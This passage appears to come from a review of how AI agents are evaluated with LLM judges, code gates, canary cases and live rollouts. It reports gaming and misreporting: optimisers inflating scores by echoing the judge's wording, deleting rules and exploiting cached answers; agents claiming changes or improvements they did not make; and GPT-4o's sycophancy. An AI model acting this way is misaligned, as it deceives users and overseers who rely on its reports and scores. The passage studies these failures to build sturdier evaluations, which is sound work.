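Their argument starts with how teams produce candidates. A developer tries many versions of a prompt and keeps those that score well, or an optimiser does the same automatically, using a language model to rewrite the prompt between tests. Either way, the process keeps any change that raises the score, whether the agent got better or the judge made a mistake in its favour. An error rate measured on ordinary outputs may therefore be too low for the outputs that survive this selection. (Trying many candidates also picks out lucky ones, even with a perfect judge, but that is a separate statistical problem.)

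Wahi (2026) argues for this view in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, drawing on several months of running prompt optimisers in production. Wahi would keep LLM judges, as the only scalable way to evaluate meaning, but demote them "from oracle to advisor".

### Ten suites and four classes of failure

Wahi's evidence comes from ten test suites. In two, with 100 and 47 cases, agents write free-form reviews of commercial contracts, and an LLM judge decides whether each review satisfies a written assertion. Another seven, with 9 to 19 cases each, test whether agents can spot contract clauses that break a policy. Code compares the agent's yes-or-no classification and quoted passage with a human reviewer's, and a judge decides whether the agent's explanation matches the reviewer's. In the tenth suite, a judge rates 54 directories of program code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser tries to bring those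 ratings closer to reference ratings.

Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalogue has twelve entries, and sorts them into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge misvalues the output | A judge gave a program that leaked memory 4 out of 5 for robustness; a human expert gave it 1 |
| Harness and metric failures | The software around the judge mishandles a result | Correct answers scored zero because they arrived as a list and the scoring script expected another format |
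| Ground-truth errors | The recorded answer is wrong | An import script marked violations as compliant |
| Reward hacking | The score rises without better work | An agent's explanations imitated the judge's preferred wording |

An optimiser can turn such an error into a lasting change. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the code judge's rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the program reading its replies silently filled in a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection rule therefore promoted the placeholder, and no one noticed until a human audit.

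The wrong labels had a worse effect. The import script marked a clause as compliant if a certain string was missing from the reviewer's record, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, but its report counted as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

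The optimiser imitated the judge's wording without exploiting a bug, by instructing the agent to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi also found that agents with access to cached answers scored 100% on the 47-case suite, compared with 68.1% in a clean run.

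### Trying to fix the judge instead

An obvious response is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this on the code-quality suite, changing the judge's prompt in five rounds after the first measurement:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
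| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve exact agreement. The sixth round changed only the order of the output, not the rubric. When the score came first, the judge gave a number and then wrote a justification for it. Wahi concludes that limiting what a judge can do works better than giving it instructions it may not follow.

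The data are thin for such a general conclusion. The last step raised the number of exact matches from 23 directories to 28, only three more than with the original prompt, and each figure comes from a single run. People rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the other 39. Wahi (2026) accepts in a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that the result doesn't show that rubric changes are generally ineffective. Putting reasons first is still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort.

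### The acceptance rule

Wahi's remedy is a system called PROCTOR, in which no component can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts a patch to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the patch. None of them has any tools. A separate orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved patches. Each patch has to pass three stages:

1. **Mechanical checks.** Code rejects a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five for an approved restructuring), or tells the agent to use tools such as file access or web search. It also rejects a patch that makes the prompt unreadable to the software or changes the required output format.
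2. **The Teacher's review.** The Teacher reads the patch and judges, for instance, whether a new rule would hold for unseen cases or merely memorises a test case.
3. **A new test run.** The orchestrator applies the patch and reruns the training cases. It keeps the patch only if the pass rate has not fallen.

Let *M* be 1 if patch *p* passes the mechanical checks and 0 if it fails, and let *T* be the same for the Teacher. *R* is the pass rate, and *S* is the current prompt. The orchestrator applies the patch only if *M*(*p*) and *T*(*p*) are both 1, and keeps it only if:

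*R*(*S* with *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*)

If *M* is 0, the patch is rejected whatever the Teacher writes. The order also saves money. In one optimisation run on the 100-case suite, the three models together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

Wahi's log records 13 rejections or reversals over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation. Six were reversals of patches that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Of the other seven, three involved patches that told the agent to use tools, two involved patches with too many examples, one involved a patch containing a placeholder, and one involved a case that no legitimate run can pass. The total probably overstates what the checks achieved. The two patches with too many examples broke a limit that the drafting model hadn't been told about, and its own instructions allowed three. The log's entry for the placeholder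 cites the empty-rubric incident, which only a human audit caught, according to the same report. The six reversals are the best evidence, but in each one the patch had passed both the mechanical checks and the Teacher before a test run exposed the problem.

The test run isn't fully deterministic. In the two contract suites, *R* consists entirely of an LLM judge's verdicts, and in the seven policy suites a judge decides one of the three scores. The patch that imitated the judge's wording would have raised that score. It was a valid prompt, so the mechanical checks might have let it through, in which case only the Teacher could have stopped it. Held-out cases would not have helped if the same judge scored them. Wahi's follow-up notes that new cases can reveal that an agent has memorised old ones, but can miss a shortcut that works on the judge in every case.

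A deployment gate can close this gap by counting a rise in judged scores as an improvement only if some result measured without the judge also rises. Requiring only that the other results not fall would be too weak, because the agent's precision never fell. But the stronger rule would also block a candidate whose only real improvement was a clearer explanation, so a person should review such cases.

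### Canary cases

A canary case has a recorded answer that no legitimate run could produce. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One case in the 47-case suite wrongly required the agent to report a single full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The runs that scored 100% had passed this case, which showed that they had obtained the recorded answers.

In the kettle example, a team could add a case in which the customer is owed $64 but the recorded answer is a refund of $17.43. If a candidate refunds exactly $17.43, the team stops the release and looks for a leak. The team doesn't need to know in advance how the answer might leak.

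Wahi adds in a follow-up that a passed canary is a reason to suspect cheating but not proof of it, because a badly written case or a scoring bug can also produce a pass. An agent that has obtained only some of the answers may fail the canary and go undetected. Wahi also recommends keeping canaries out of the main score, because they would lower every honest agent's result. In Wahi's smallest suite, which has nine cases, a single canary would limit a perfect agent to 88.9%.

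Code should score the canary, because a lenient judge might accept the sensible $64 refund and set off a false alarm. The canary also has to stay out of the development set, because an optimiser may respond to a wrong recorded answer by deleting rules, as happened with the tax rules.

### Experiments with a known right answer

Wahi's report describes incidents and has no control group. Two experiments from 2026 test parts of the argument more directly.

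Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, kept the agent the same and changed only the evaluator that decided whether to accept its work. The agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from site features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. A stronger model then judged the work by reading the site's files and the agent's changes. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. In a second task, where the files themselves showed whether the agent had succeeded, the judge no longer mistook failure for progress.

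This was a small pilot with one agent, and the judge had to predict the output of a formula it had never seen, so the judge's high error rate doesn't apply to judges in general. The contrast between the two tasks matters more because it suggests that a better judge cannot make up for missing evidence.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) studied what happens when a search selects for a judge's approval. A model wrote solutions to small programming tasks in 12 rounds of eight, starting each new round from the two best so far. Half of a solution's score came from unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged it using a popular evaluation tool with its recommended settings. Hidden tests that played no part in the selection measured whether the solutions were correct.

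One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The faulty program merged the intervals 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, which don't touch. The judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

These results also weaken the case for relying on deterministic checks. Every solution to this task passed all the unit tests available to the search, because none of those tests included an input on which the correct and faulty programs differed. A gate that used those tests to decide would have promoted the same faulty programs. The hidden tests caught the error because they included randomly generated intervals.

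The gap between score and correctness appeared in the first round, so the search seems mostly to have preserved a misunderstanding that the programming model and the judge shared, without needing to look for a weakness. On a second task, 37 and 41 of the 96 solutions had misleadingly high scores, but both runs ended with correct programs. The problem never appeared on two easier tasks.

Gozel then had the judge solve each task before seeing any candidates and compare them with its own solution. This eliminated the problem on the interval task. On the second task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of misleading scores rose to 50 and 75. A team can check for this danger with little effort by having the judge attempt the tasks and testing its answers with code. The larger judge solved the interval task in one of three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it in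 all three. When Haiku served as the judge, only 4 of 96 solutions received misleadingly high scores.

Optimising against a judge can also work well. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), a judge compared the outputs of 20 prompts in pairs to find the best prompt for each task. The search found the second-best prompt on one task but only the sixth- to eighth-best on another. Using a stronger judge on that second task led to better prompts. The danger therefore depends on the judge and the task, and the case for a code veto is strongest where a team hasn't measured how well its judge does on the task at hand.

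### Maiorano's release gate

Maiorano tested a gate built largely on run records over four weeks, while developing the marketing assistant mentioned earlier. The gate measures five things:

| Measure | Required for promotion |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% |
| Context kept across multi-turn research | At least 90% |
| Response time that 95% of requests stay within | Under 15 seconds |
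| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers needing evidence that cite a source | At least 80% |

A candidate that narrowly misses a requirement goes to a person for review. One that falls below 70% of a required rate (for example, below 56% for citing sources) is rejected outright.

In 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 builds, rejected two and sent none to a person. Both rejected builds completed 100% of their tasks but cited a source in only 50% of the answers that needed one. A gate that measured only task completion would have promoted them, which is a good reason to measure each quality separately.

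The study provides little evidence beyond that. Both rejections came in the first two runs, and the gate then approved everything. The assistant had no outside customers yet, so nobody knows whether those 36 promotions were right. Maiorano also removed measures from the gate to see how many "severe" failures it would then promote. But the severe failures were the two builds that the full gate had rejected, so the full gate was bound to catch both. Those builds had failed only the citation measure, so a gate without it was bound to promote both.

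The 60-case comparison with an LLM judge, mentioned earlier, is more informative. The kappa between the judge and the gate was only 0.13. The gate failed 20 of the cases, 16 for slow responses and four for faults such as sending the request to the wrong agent. The judge, which saw only the response text, accepted 13 of the 20, including the four with faults.

The judge's poor agreement with the gate doesn't make it a bad judge, because two people who read the same responses agreed with the gate about as poorly, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00. The judge also rejected nine of the 40 cases that the gate had passed, for problems such as cut-off answers and invented product features. The run record and the text contain different evidence, so a team needs to check both. The study gives no reason to let either the gate or the judge overrule the other on problems that only the other can detect.

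### Qualities that code cannot measure

A team that lets deterministic checks decide may end up measuring only what is easy to measure. Maiorano's gate, for example, checks whether an answer cites a source but not whether the source supports the claim.

Supporters reply that most cases have parts that code can check, and that the judge can still advise on the rest. Jarmak uses a deterministic check as the main score for every task in one benchmark, and lets models flag suspicious runs without changing that score. Tasks with no suitable code check, such as reviewing a design, go into a separate group, where a judge calibrated against experts effectively decides.

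The reply works well for screening out broken candidates but gives little help in choosing between two versions that work. Suppose both versions in the running example pass every code check on all 200 cases. The 3-point drop then comes entirely from qualities that only the judge assessed. If the judge's advice has no effect, the gate misses a possible decline in quality, but if the advice can block the release, the judge is deciding after all. Jarmak points out that an advisory signal has no effect unless a person or a later gate acts on it. The team therefore has to decide in advance how large a drop in the judge's scores will send the candidate to a person for review.

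### Correct work that code rejects

Rigid checks also fail good answers. Wahi's policy suites compare the passage the agent quotes with the one the reviewer marked. They divide the number of distinct words the passages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and require at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked 100 distinct words and the agent quoted only the 40 that mattered, the agent scores 0.4 and fails. A check that searches the kettle agent's message for "5 to 10 business days" would also reject "one to two weeks".

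Such errors are especially harmful when a check can block a release on its own. If a single failure blocks the release and the check wrongly fails 1% of correct runs, independently of one another, a perfect candidate has only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing 200 cases.

A code check should have a veto only if its failures leave almost no room for doubt, such as a missing refund or another customer's data in the reply. Other code checks can count toward a pass rate or send the case to a person. The AGO gate similarly separates failures that block a release from failures that trigger a review. The rule "code overrules the judge" is too broad, because a crude word-matching check may be less reliable than a good judge.

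### Faults in the deterministic layer

The empty-rubric incident in Wahi's report is an awkward example for this view, because code, not an LLM judge, decided that the new prompt was better. The code read the ratings, calculated the mean error and applied the selection rule, and the fault was in that code. The deletion of the tax rules also began with an import script.

The pseudocode published in Maiorano's paper is a smaller example. It treats every measure as if higher were better, so taken literally it would reject any build with a response time below 10.5 seconds. The real gate must work differently, because it promoted a build with a response time of 8.0 seconds.

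Code can also work exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. For one day, Jarmak's benchmark scored agents by the share of relevant files they returned, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning the whole repository. Jarmak replaced the measure with one that also penalises irrelevant files.

Test results can also vary for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran only 3.2% of builds without changing the code, but 68% of those builds gave a different result. Developers probably rerun builds whose results they already distrust, so the rate for all builds would be lower.

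Supporters can reply that people can find and permanently fix a fault in code, whereas a judge's errors are harder to locate and may return with the next model. That is a fair point if the team tests its checks, for example by running them on deliberately broken outputs. Gozel did this with 16 faulty programs, and the hidden tests caught 15. Jarmak records a missing or unreadable result as "indeterminate", repeats the test and keeps a record of every attempt, because rerunning a test until it passes would favour lucky candidates. In another of Jarmak's systems, the gate reads its rules from the existing version of the project, so a candidate can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

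### The auditor is a language model too

The Teacher in Wahi's report has the same weaknesses as the judges the report criticises. It approved all six patches that later lowered the pass rate. When it rejects a patch, the drafting model can try again up to three times with a record of the earlier objections, so a patch that is eventually approved may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. Wahi acknowledges both problems. The report also proposes a judge with four roles, which Wahi has not tested. In this design, one model argues for the output, another argues against it, and confirmed defects automatically limit the score.

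Wahi's answer is to limit the Teacher, which can reject a patch but cannot override a failed check or a lower pass rate by approving one. A deployment gate can limit its judge in the same way, letting it send a candidate to a person but not excuse a failed check. Even a very lenient judge then cannot cause a promotion that the code checks alone would have prevented. However, the gate still depends on the judge to catch problems in qualities the code doesn't check.

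## The view that an offline gate can screen candidates but not choose between good ones

A gate can reliably reject an agent that has stopped issuing refunds, but few candidates are that bad. Most are small changes to an agent that already works, and the team wants to know whether the new version is slightly better or worse. On the most sceptical of the four views, an offline test can't show which, so the team should base its final choice on what happens when real people use the candidate.

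The best evidence for the first half of this view comes from *GAUGE*, in which Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) of Amazon audited a common kind of gate for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, a judge scores the conversation, and the team promotes the agent with the higher average score. *GAUGE* compared the judge's ranking of agents with how often each agent did what the customer needed.

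### How the Amazon study worked

The agents handled simulated customer service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, 114 for a shop and 50 for an airline. The researchers ran models from six providers, most of them at two temperatures, which gave 25 agent configurations and about 3,700 conversations.

For the airline tasks, code alone decided whether the agent had succeeded, by checking the final state of the database and whether the agent had given the customer the required information. For the shop tasks, code checked the database and a language model then checked certain statements. The model's verdict changed the result in only 4.5% of the runs where it applied.

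Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) scored the conversations from 1 to 7. Each was prompted to act as an operations supervisor deciding whether the agent was safe to release. They saw the task and the tool calls, and had to put following company policy and solving the customer's problem ahead of politeness.

The researchers also collected satisfaction scores from a judge that was given only the messages and rated how the conversation felt from an ordinary shopper's point of view. Three people rated 150 conversations in the same way.

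### A good ranking that fails on close pairs

Opus 4.8, the main judge, ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the success check, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The other three judges' correlations were between 0.84 and 0.94. But the agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and it is easy to tell a very weak agent from a very strong one.

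Comparing the agents two at a time gives a less flattering result:

| Difference in success rate | Pairs where Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful agent |
|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 45% |
| Under 10 points | 31% |
| Under 15 points | 26% |
| 10 points or more | 0.9% |

The 3-point drop in the running example falls in the first row, where the judge was barely better than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. Such small differences are normal among good agents. In the top half of the ranking, 55% of pairs differed by less than 10 points. Among the best 11 agents, no judge's ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the ranking by success.

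A large part of the 31% could come from errors in the measured success rates, which are also estimates, rather than from the judge. The stronger agents' success rates have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points. If the measured gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 10 points and the runs were independent, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on about a fifth of close pairs.

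Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation. Of the 87 close pairs, 60 were misordered by at least one of the five scores they compared, but only four were misordered by all five. If the success measure were at fault, all five scores should disagree with it on the same pairs more often. Yet they also report that the judges tend to get the same close pairs wrong, and they conclude that the success measure's resolution is the limit. The 31% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 11.6% to 50%.

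With roughly 150 conversations per agent, neither a strong judge nor a check made mostly of code could reliably identify the better of two agents whose success rates were less than 10 points apart. Choosing the wrong one therefore lowers success by less than 10 points, but a team that releases every week can make that mistake many times.

The study also measured whether judges favour models from their own provider. Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the rest. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differed in the same way, by 0.67 points. This comparison can't show which judge is biased, since Opus 4.8 might have been too generous to Claude agents or GPT-5.5 too harsh.

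The bias hardly changed the ranking. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both put the three OpenAI agents in the top three places, although those agents ranked third, seventh and ninth by success, and a Claude agent ranked first. The bias matters more if the gate has a fixed pass mark, because three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale can decide whether a candidate passes.

### Satisfied customers whose problem remained

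In this study, the panel's satisfaction ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent had done its job. The judges would still have passed a check against human ratings. Two of them correlated with the panel's ratings at 0.85 and 0.83, and the panelists' ratings correlated with each other at 0.85.

In one conversation, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt in polyester. The agent said it had made both changes, but it had left one order unchanged. The customer left satisfied. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, and the satisfaction judge gave it 7. The judge that could see the tool calls also missed the error and gave it 7.

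Counting a score of 5 or more as acceptance gives these failure rates:

| Rater | Conversations | Failed among those accepted | Failed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, messages only | Panel's sample | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.8, messages only | Panel's sample | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.8, task and tool calls | Panel's sample | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.8, messages only | All 25 agents | 32.7% | 40.2% |
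| Opus 4.8, task and tool calls | All 25 agents | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The first row shows the study's most striking result, that people's satisfaction with a conversation did not indicate whether the agent had succeeded. But the panel accepted only 40 conversations, of which 23 had failed, so the true failure rate among accepted conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations, −0.15, is better evidence. With that many conversations, any positive link is probably very weak.

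The panel's ratings of the other four qualities, including clarity and perceived helpfulness, were no better at identifying successful conversations. For each of the five qualities, between 56% and 64% of the conversations with high marks had failed.

This is partly because the panelists were asked to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics, and saw none of the tool calls. Nobody asked them whether the agent had succeeded, so the result doesn't show that people are bad at judging success. If a team calibrates its judge on ratings of how a conversation felt, it should not use that judge to decide whether an agent works.

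Giving the judge the task and the tool calls cut the failure rate among accepted conversations from 40.2% to 20.0% across the 25 agents in the main set, but only from 57.3% to 47.6% on the panel's sample. One likely reason for the difference is that the main set includes some very weak agents, whose failures are easy to spot. A team comparing two good versions would probably see the smaller benefit.

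The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations of known quality, four of which they had deliberately impaired. One of the four had to stop after six steps and never completed a task. The panel still gave it 4.64 out of 7, the second-highest average of the 12, because each message read well until the conversation stopped. The judge with the full record gave it 2.7.

Satisfaction scores also depended on the simulated customer's personality. Two of the six personalities were an anxious customer and a sceptical one who haggled. Agents succeeded in 38% of cases with each, but the satisfaction judge's average scores for the two differed by 1.2 points. A team that tuned its agent to raise such a score could spend months on tone without solving more problems.

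### Cheaper checks and a testing schedule

A judge's verdict on an agent cost about $0.60 in this study, and Bodhwani and colleagues looked for something cheaper. The simplest option was a completion check, which uses the existing logs to determine whether the conversation reached its end, at no extra cost. Across the 12 configurations of Sonnet 4.5, it correlated with success slightly better than the judge did (0.87 against 0.80).

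The completion check did well on the agents the researchers had deliberately weakened because most of the limits they imposed cut conversations short. Among the 25 main agents, 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations ended normally, and the check's correlation with success fell to 0.51. The check is worth running on every change because it is free, but passing it is very weak evidence that an agent does its task well.

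None of the 21 signals the researchers tried, including averages of several judges, solved the problem of close pairs. The average of all four judges was wrong on 27 of the 87 close pairs, the same number as the best single judge. Correcting the judge's scores for each type of customer raised their correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting, but the correlation was only 0.68 for a type of customer left out of the fitting.

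Only abstention helped, which meant leaving two agents unranked when the gap between their scores was small enough to be random variation. The gate then ranked between 31% and 49% of the close pairs, depending on the threshold, and its error rate fell to 14.8%. That is about four mistakes in 27 pairs, so the improvement is uncertain, but the principle is sound. The AGO gate's review state similarly sends doubtful candidates to a person.

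The researchers recommend a schedule they call "calibrate-then-trust". A team using it first runs an audit on a benchmark where code can verify success, to learn how large the gap between candidates must be for the judge to detect it reliably. The completion check then runs on every change, and the judge ranks candidates that differ by at least that much. The team repeats the audit when it changes the judge or the simulated customer, when the candidates are a different kind of agent, or when the candidates are nearly equal.

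The last condition weakens the schedule. If most candidates are close to the incumbent, the team has to run the expensive audit for most releases, and an audit the size of this one can't separate close pairs anyway. A team with a trustworthy success check could also apply it directly to every candidate, as supporters of deterministic checks propose. The schedule makes most sense when such a check is available only on a benchmark, not on the team's own cases.

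### Simulated customers

An offline test of a conversational agent needs a simulated user, and the choice of user can affect the score as much as the choice of agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulated customer between two tests could mistake the resulting 9-point gain for an improvement in its agent.

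They then had people in four countries play the customer on 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants, compared with an average of 50% with simulated customers on the same tasks. The gaps were larger within groups of tasks and went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each.

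An average also hides differences between groups of users. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Tests with simulated customers predicted the agent's results much less accurately for AAVE speakers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing a customer. The simulators also gave more details at once and rarely got angry. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study improved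 some of its habits but made it less like them overall.

A gate compares two versions against the same simulated customer, so part of this error cancels out. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated their shop tasks with GPT-5.4 as the customer instead of Sonnet 4.5, and the judge's ranking still correlated with success at 0.93. The error doesn't cancel if the two versions differ in how they handle real customers' behaviour. A candidate that handles vague or impatient customers better will not score higher in a test where every customer is clear and polite, and may score lower if it asks more questions.

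Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. This is a sensible compromise, but close candidates will be even harder to separate with the smaller set.

Their study also raises a doubt about the success measure in the Amazon study. People who rated the agent after each conversation judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's code failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The Amazon researchers would say that a confident agent fooled these people. Zhou and colleagues put more of the blame on the code, which accepts only one final state of the database and can reject other good solutions.

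Both explanations are probably right about some cases. The T-shirt customer was misled. But Anthropic's guide notes that the flight-booking task Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole came from τ²-bench, so a customer happy with that result would count as satisfied while the task counted as failed. To find out how often each explanation holds, someone would have to check the disputed conversations against the database. Until then, the claim that satisfaction is unrelated to success depends on trusting the benchmark's definition of success.

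### Faults that only use revealed

The second half of the sceptical view is that live evidence can decide where offline tests can't. This goes beyond the Amazon study, which recommends a better offline audit and did not test any agent on real customers. Teams collect live evidence in three main ways. In a staged rollout, the candidate handles a small share of real requests, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns users to the candidate or the incumbent and compares the outcomes. In monitoring, the team tracks errors and complaints after release.

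The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is the best-known case of a fault that offline tests missed. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The case supports live testing less than it first seems to, because the update had also passed an A/B test. That test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new model liked it. OpenAI gave their response more weight than its expert testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

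Users' ratings had also helped cause the problem. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It therefore used user approval both as part of the model's training and as a test of the result. An offline evaluation of flattery might have caught the fault before it reached users, and OpenAI has since added such evaluations to its release process.

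The faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 are stronger evidence for this view. The length limits described earlier were one of three problems. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its internal tests, the lower setting gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April, after users complained that the agent had become less intelligent.

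Here the offline test had measured the loss of quality, but it couldn't measure how much added speed the company's users would accept in exchange. The same limit applies to any change that makes an agent cheaper or faster but slightly worse, because reference sets don't record how users weigh those gains against quality.

Better offline tests could, however, in principle have caught the other two faults, the length limits and the caching bug in idle sessions, but users noticed all three first. Anthropic now plans a broader set of evaluations and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence.

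Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave a similar reason in 2026 for testing on live traffic as well as on its own benchmark. It said live tests find regressions where the output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer using it.

Some faults lie outside the configuration that a gate tests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One of them sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Three weeks later, a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Even a perfect offline evaluation of the model would have missed this fault, because it was in the servers. Anthropic normally releases to a small group first, but these live trials didn't catch the bugs either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and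 the company's evaluations missed the damage.

### Where live tests fail

An A/B test exposes real people to a bad agent's mistakes. A week of slightly worse drafts is tolerable if staff check the replies, but if the candidate can send money or reveal personal data, its first mistake may be irreversible. Limiting the test to 1% of customers exposes fewer people but doesn't reduce the harm to a customer whose data is leaked.

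Live tests are also slow. Anthropic says in its guide that an A/B test takes days or weeks to reach a significant result, even with plenty of traffic. To detect a drop from 85% to 82% four times out of five, a team needs about 2,400 conversations with each version. A support agent that handles 100 conversations a day would need seven weeks, during which the team couldn't change either version. Real users also bring different requests to each version, so the team can't compare the two on the same cases.

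That calculation assumes that someone knows which live conversations succeeded, and usually nobody does. Unlike the cases in a reference set, live conversations have no required end state to check against, so the team has to rely on an LLM judge, whose errors are the original problem, or on users' reactions. Few users leave feedback, and those who do mostly report severe problems without explaining them. In both of Anthropic's incidents, the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation.

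Live tests are worst at catching errors that are rare and severe. If an agent reveals another customer's data once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such leak. An offline set can include 50 cases designed to provoke this leak.

Users also reward what pleases them, as the GPT-4o update showed. The kettle agent that promised a refund in 3 business days would probably get better ratings on the day than one that correctly said 5 to 10. A team can reduce this problem by measuring a later outcome that depends less on how pleasing the reply was, such as whether the customer writes again about the same order within two weeks, but this makes the test even slower.

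In the running example, a sceptic would say that a drop of 3 points on 200 cases doesn't settle whether to deploy the candidate. If the candidate has no other advantage, keeping the incumbent is simplest. If it is much cheaper or fixes a known fault, and its mistakes are easy to undo, the team could give it a small share of traffic and count repeat contacts. If it can make irreversible mistakes, the team should first write more offline cases that test for them, because a live trial would expose customers to those mistakes and still might not show how often they happen.

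## Does a judge's measured accuracy hold for the next candidate?

A team measures its judge's accuracy on outputs it already has, mostly from the current agent and older versions. It then uses the judge to score a candidate that did not exist when people labeled those outputs. Some teams trust the judge's scores because it agreed with people on the old outputs. Others correct the scores using error rates, which often come from the old outputs too. Both approaches can fail if the judge makes different mistakes on the candidate's outputs.

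### How unequal errors reverse a comparison

Suppose the incumbent actually succeeds on 80% of cases and the candidate on 75%. If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 for both agents, the incumbent scores 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) and the candidate scores 70%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the incumbent still scores higher.

Now suppose the candidate's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.6. The candidate then scores 0.9 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 77.5%. It looks 3.5 points better than the incumbent when it is 5 points worse. On 200 cases, the judge would accept 20 of the candidate's 50 failures and 4 of the incumbent's 40. Accepting 13 of the 50 would be enough to hide the whole decline.

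An overall agreement figure would hide the problem. The judge is right on 90% of the incumbent's runs and 82.5% of the candidate's, which comes to 86% of all runs. That is within the range of agreement between two people on the benchmarks described earlier.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* gives an exact formula for the distortion. With θ for a version's true pass rate, the judge's net error on that version is:

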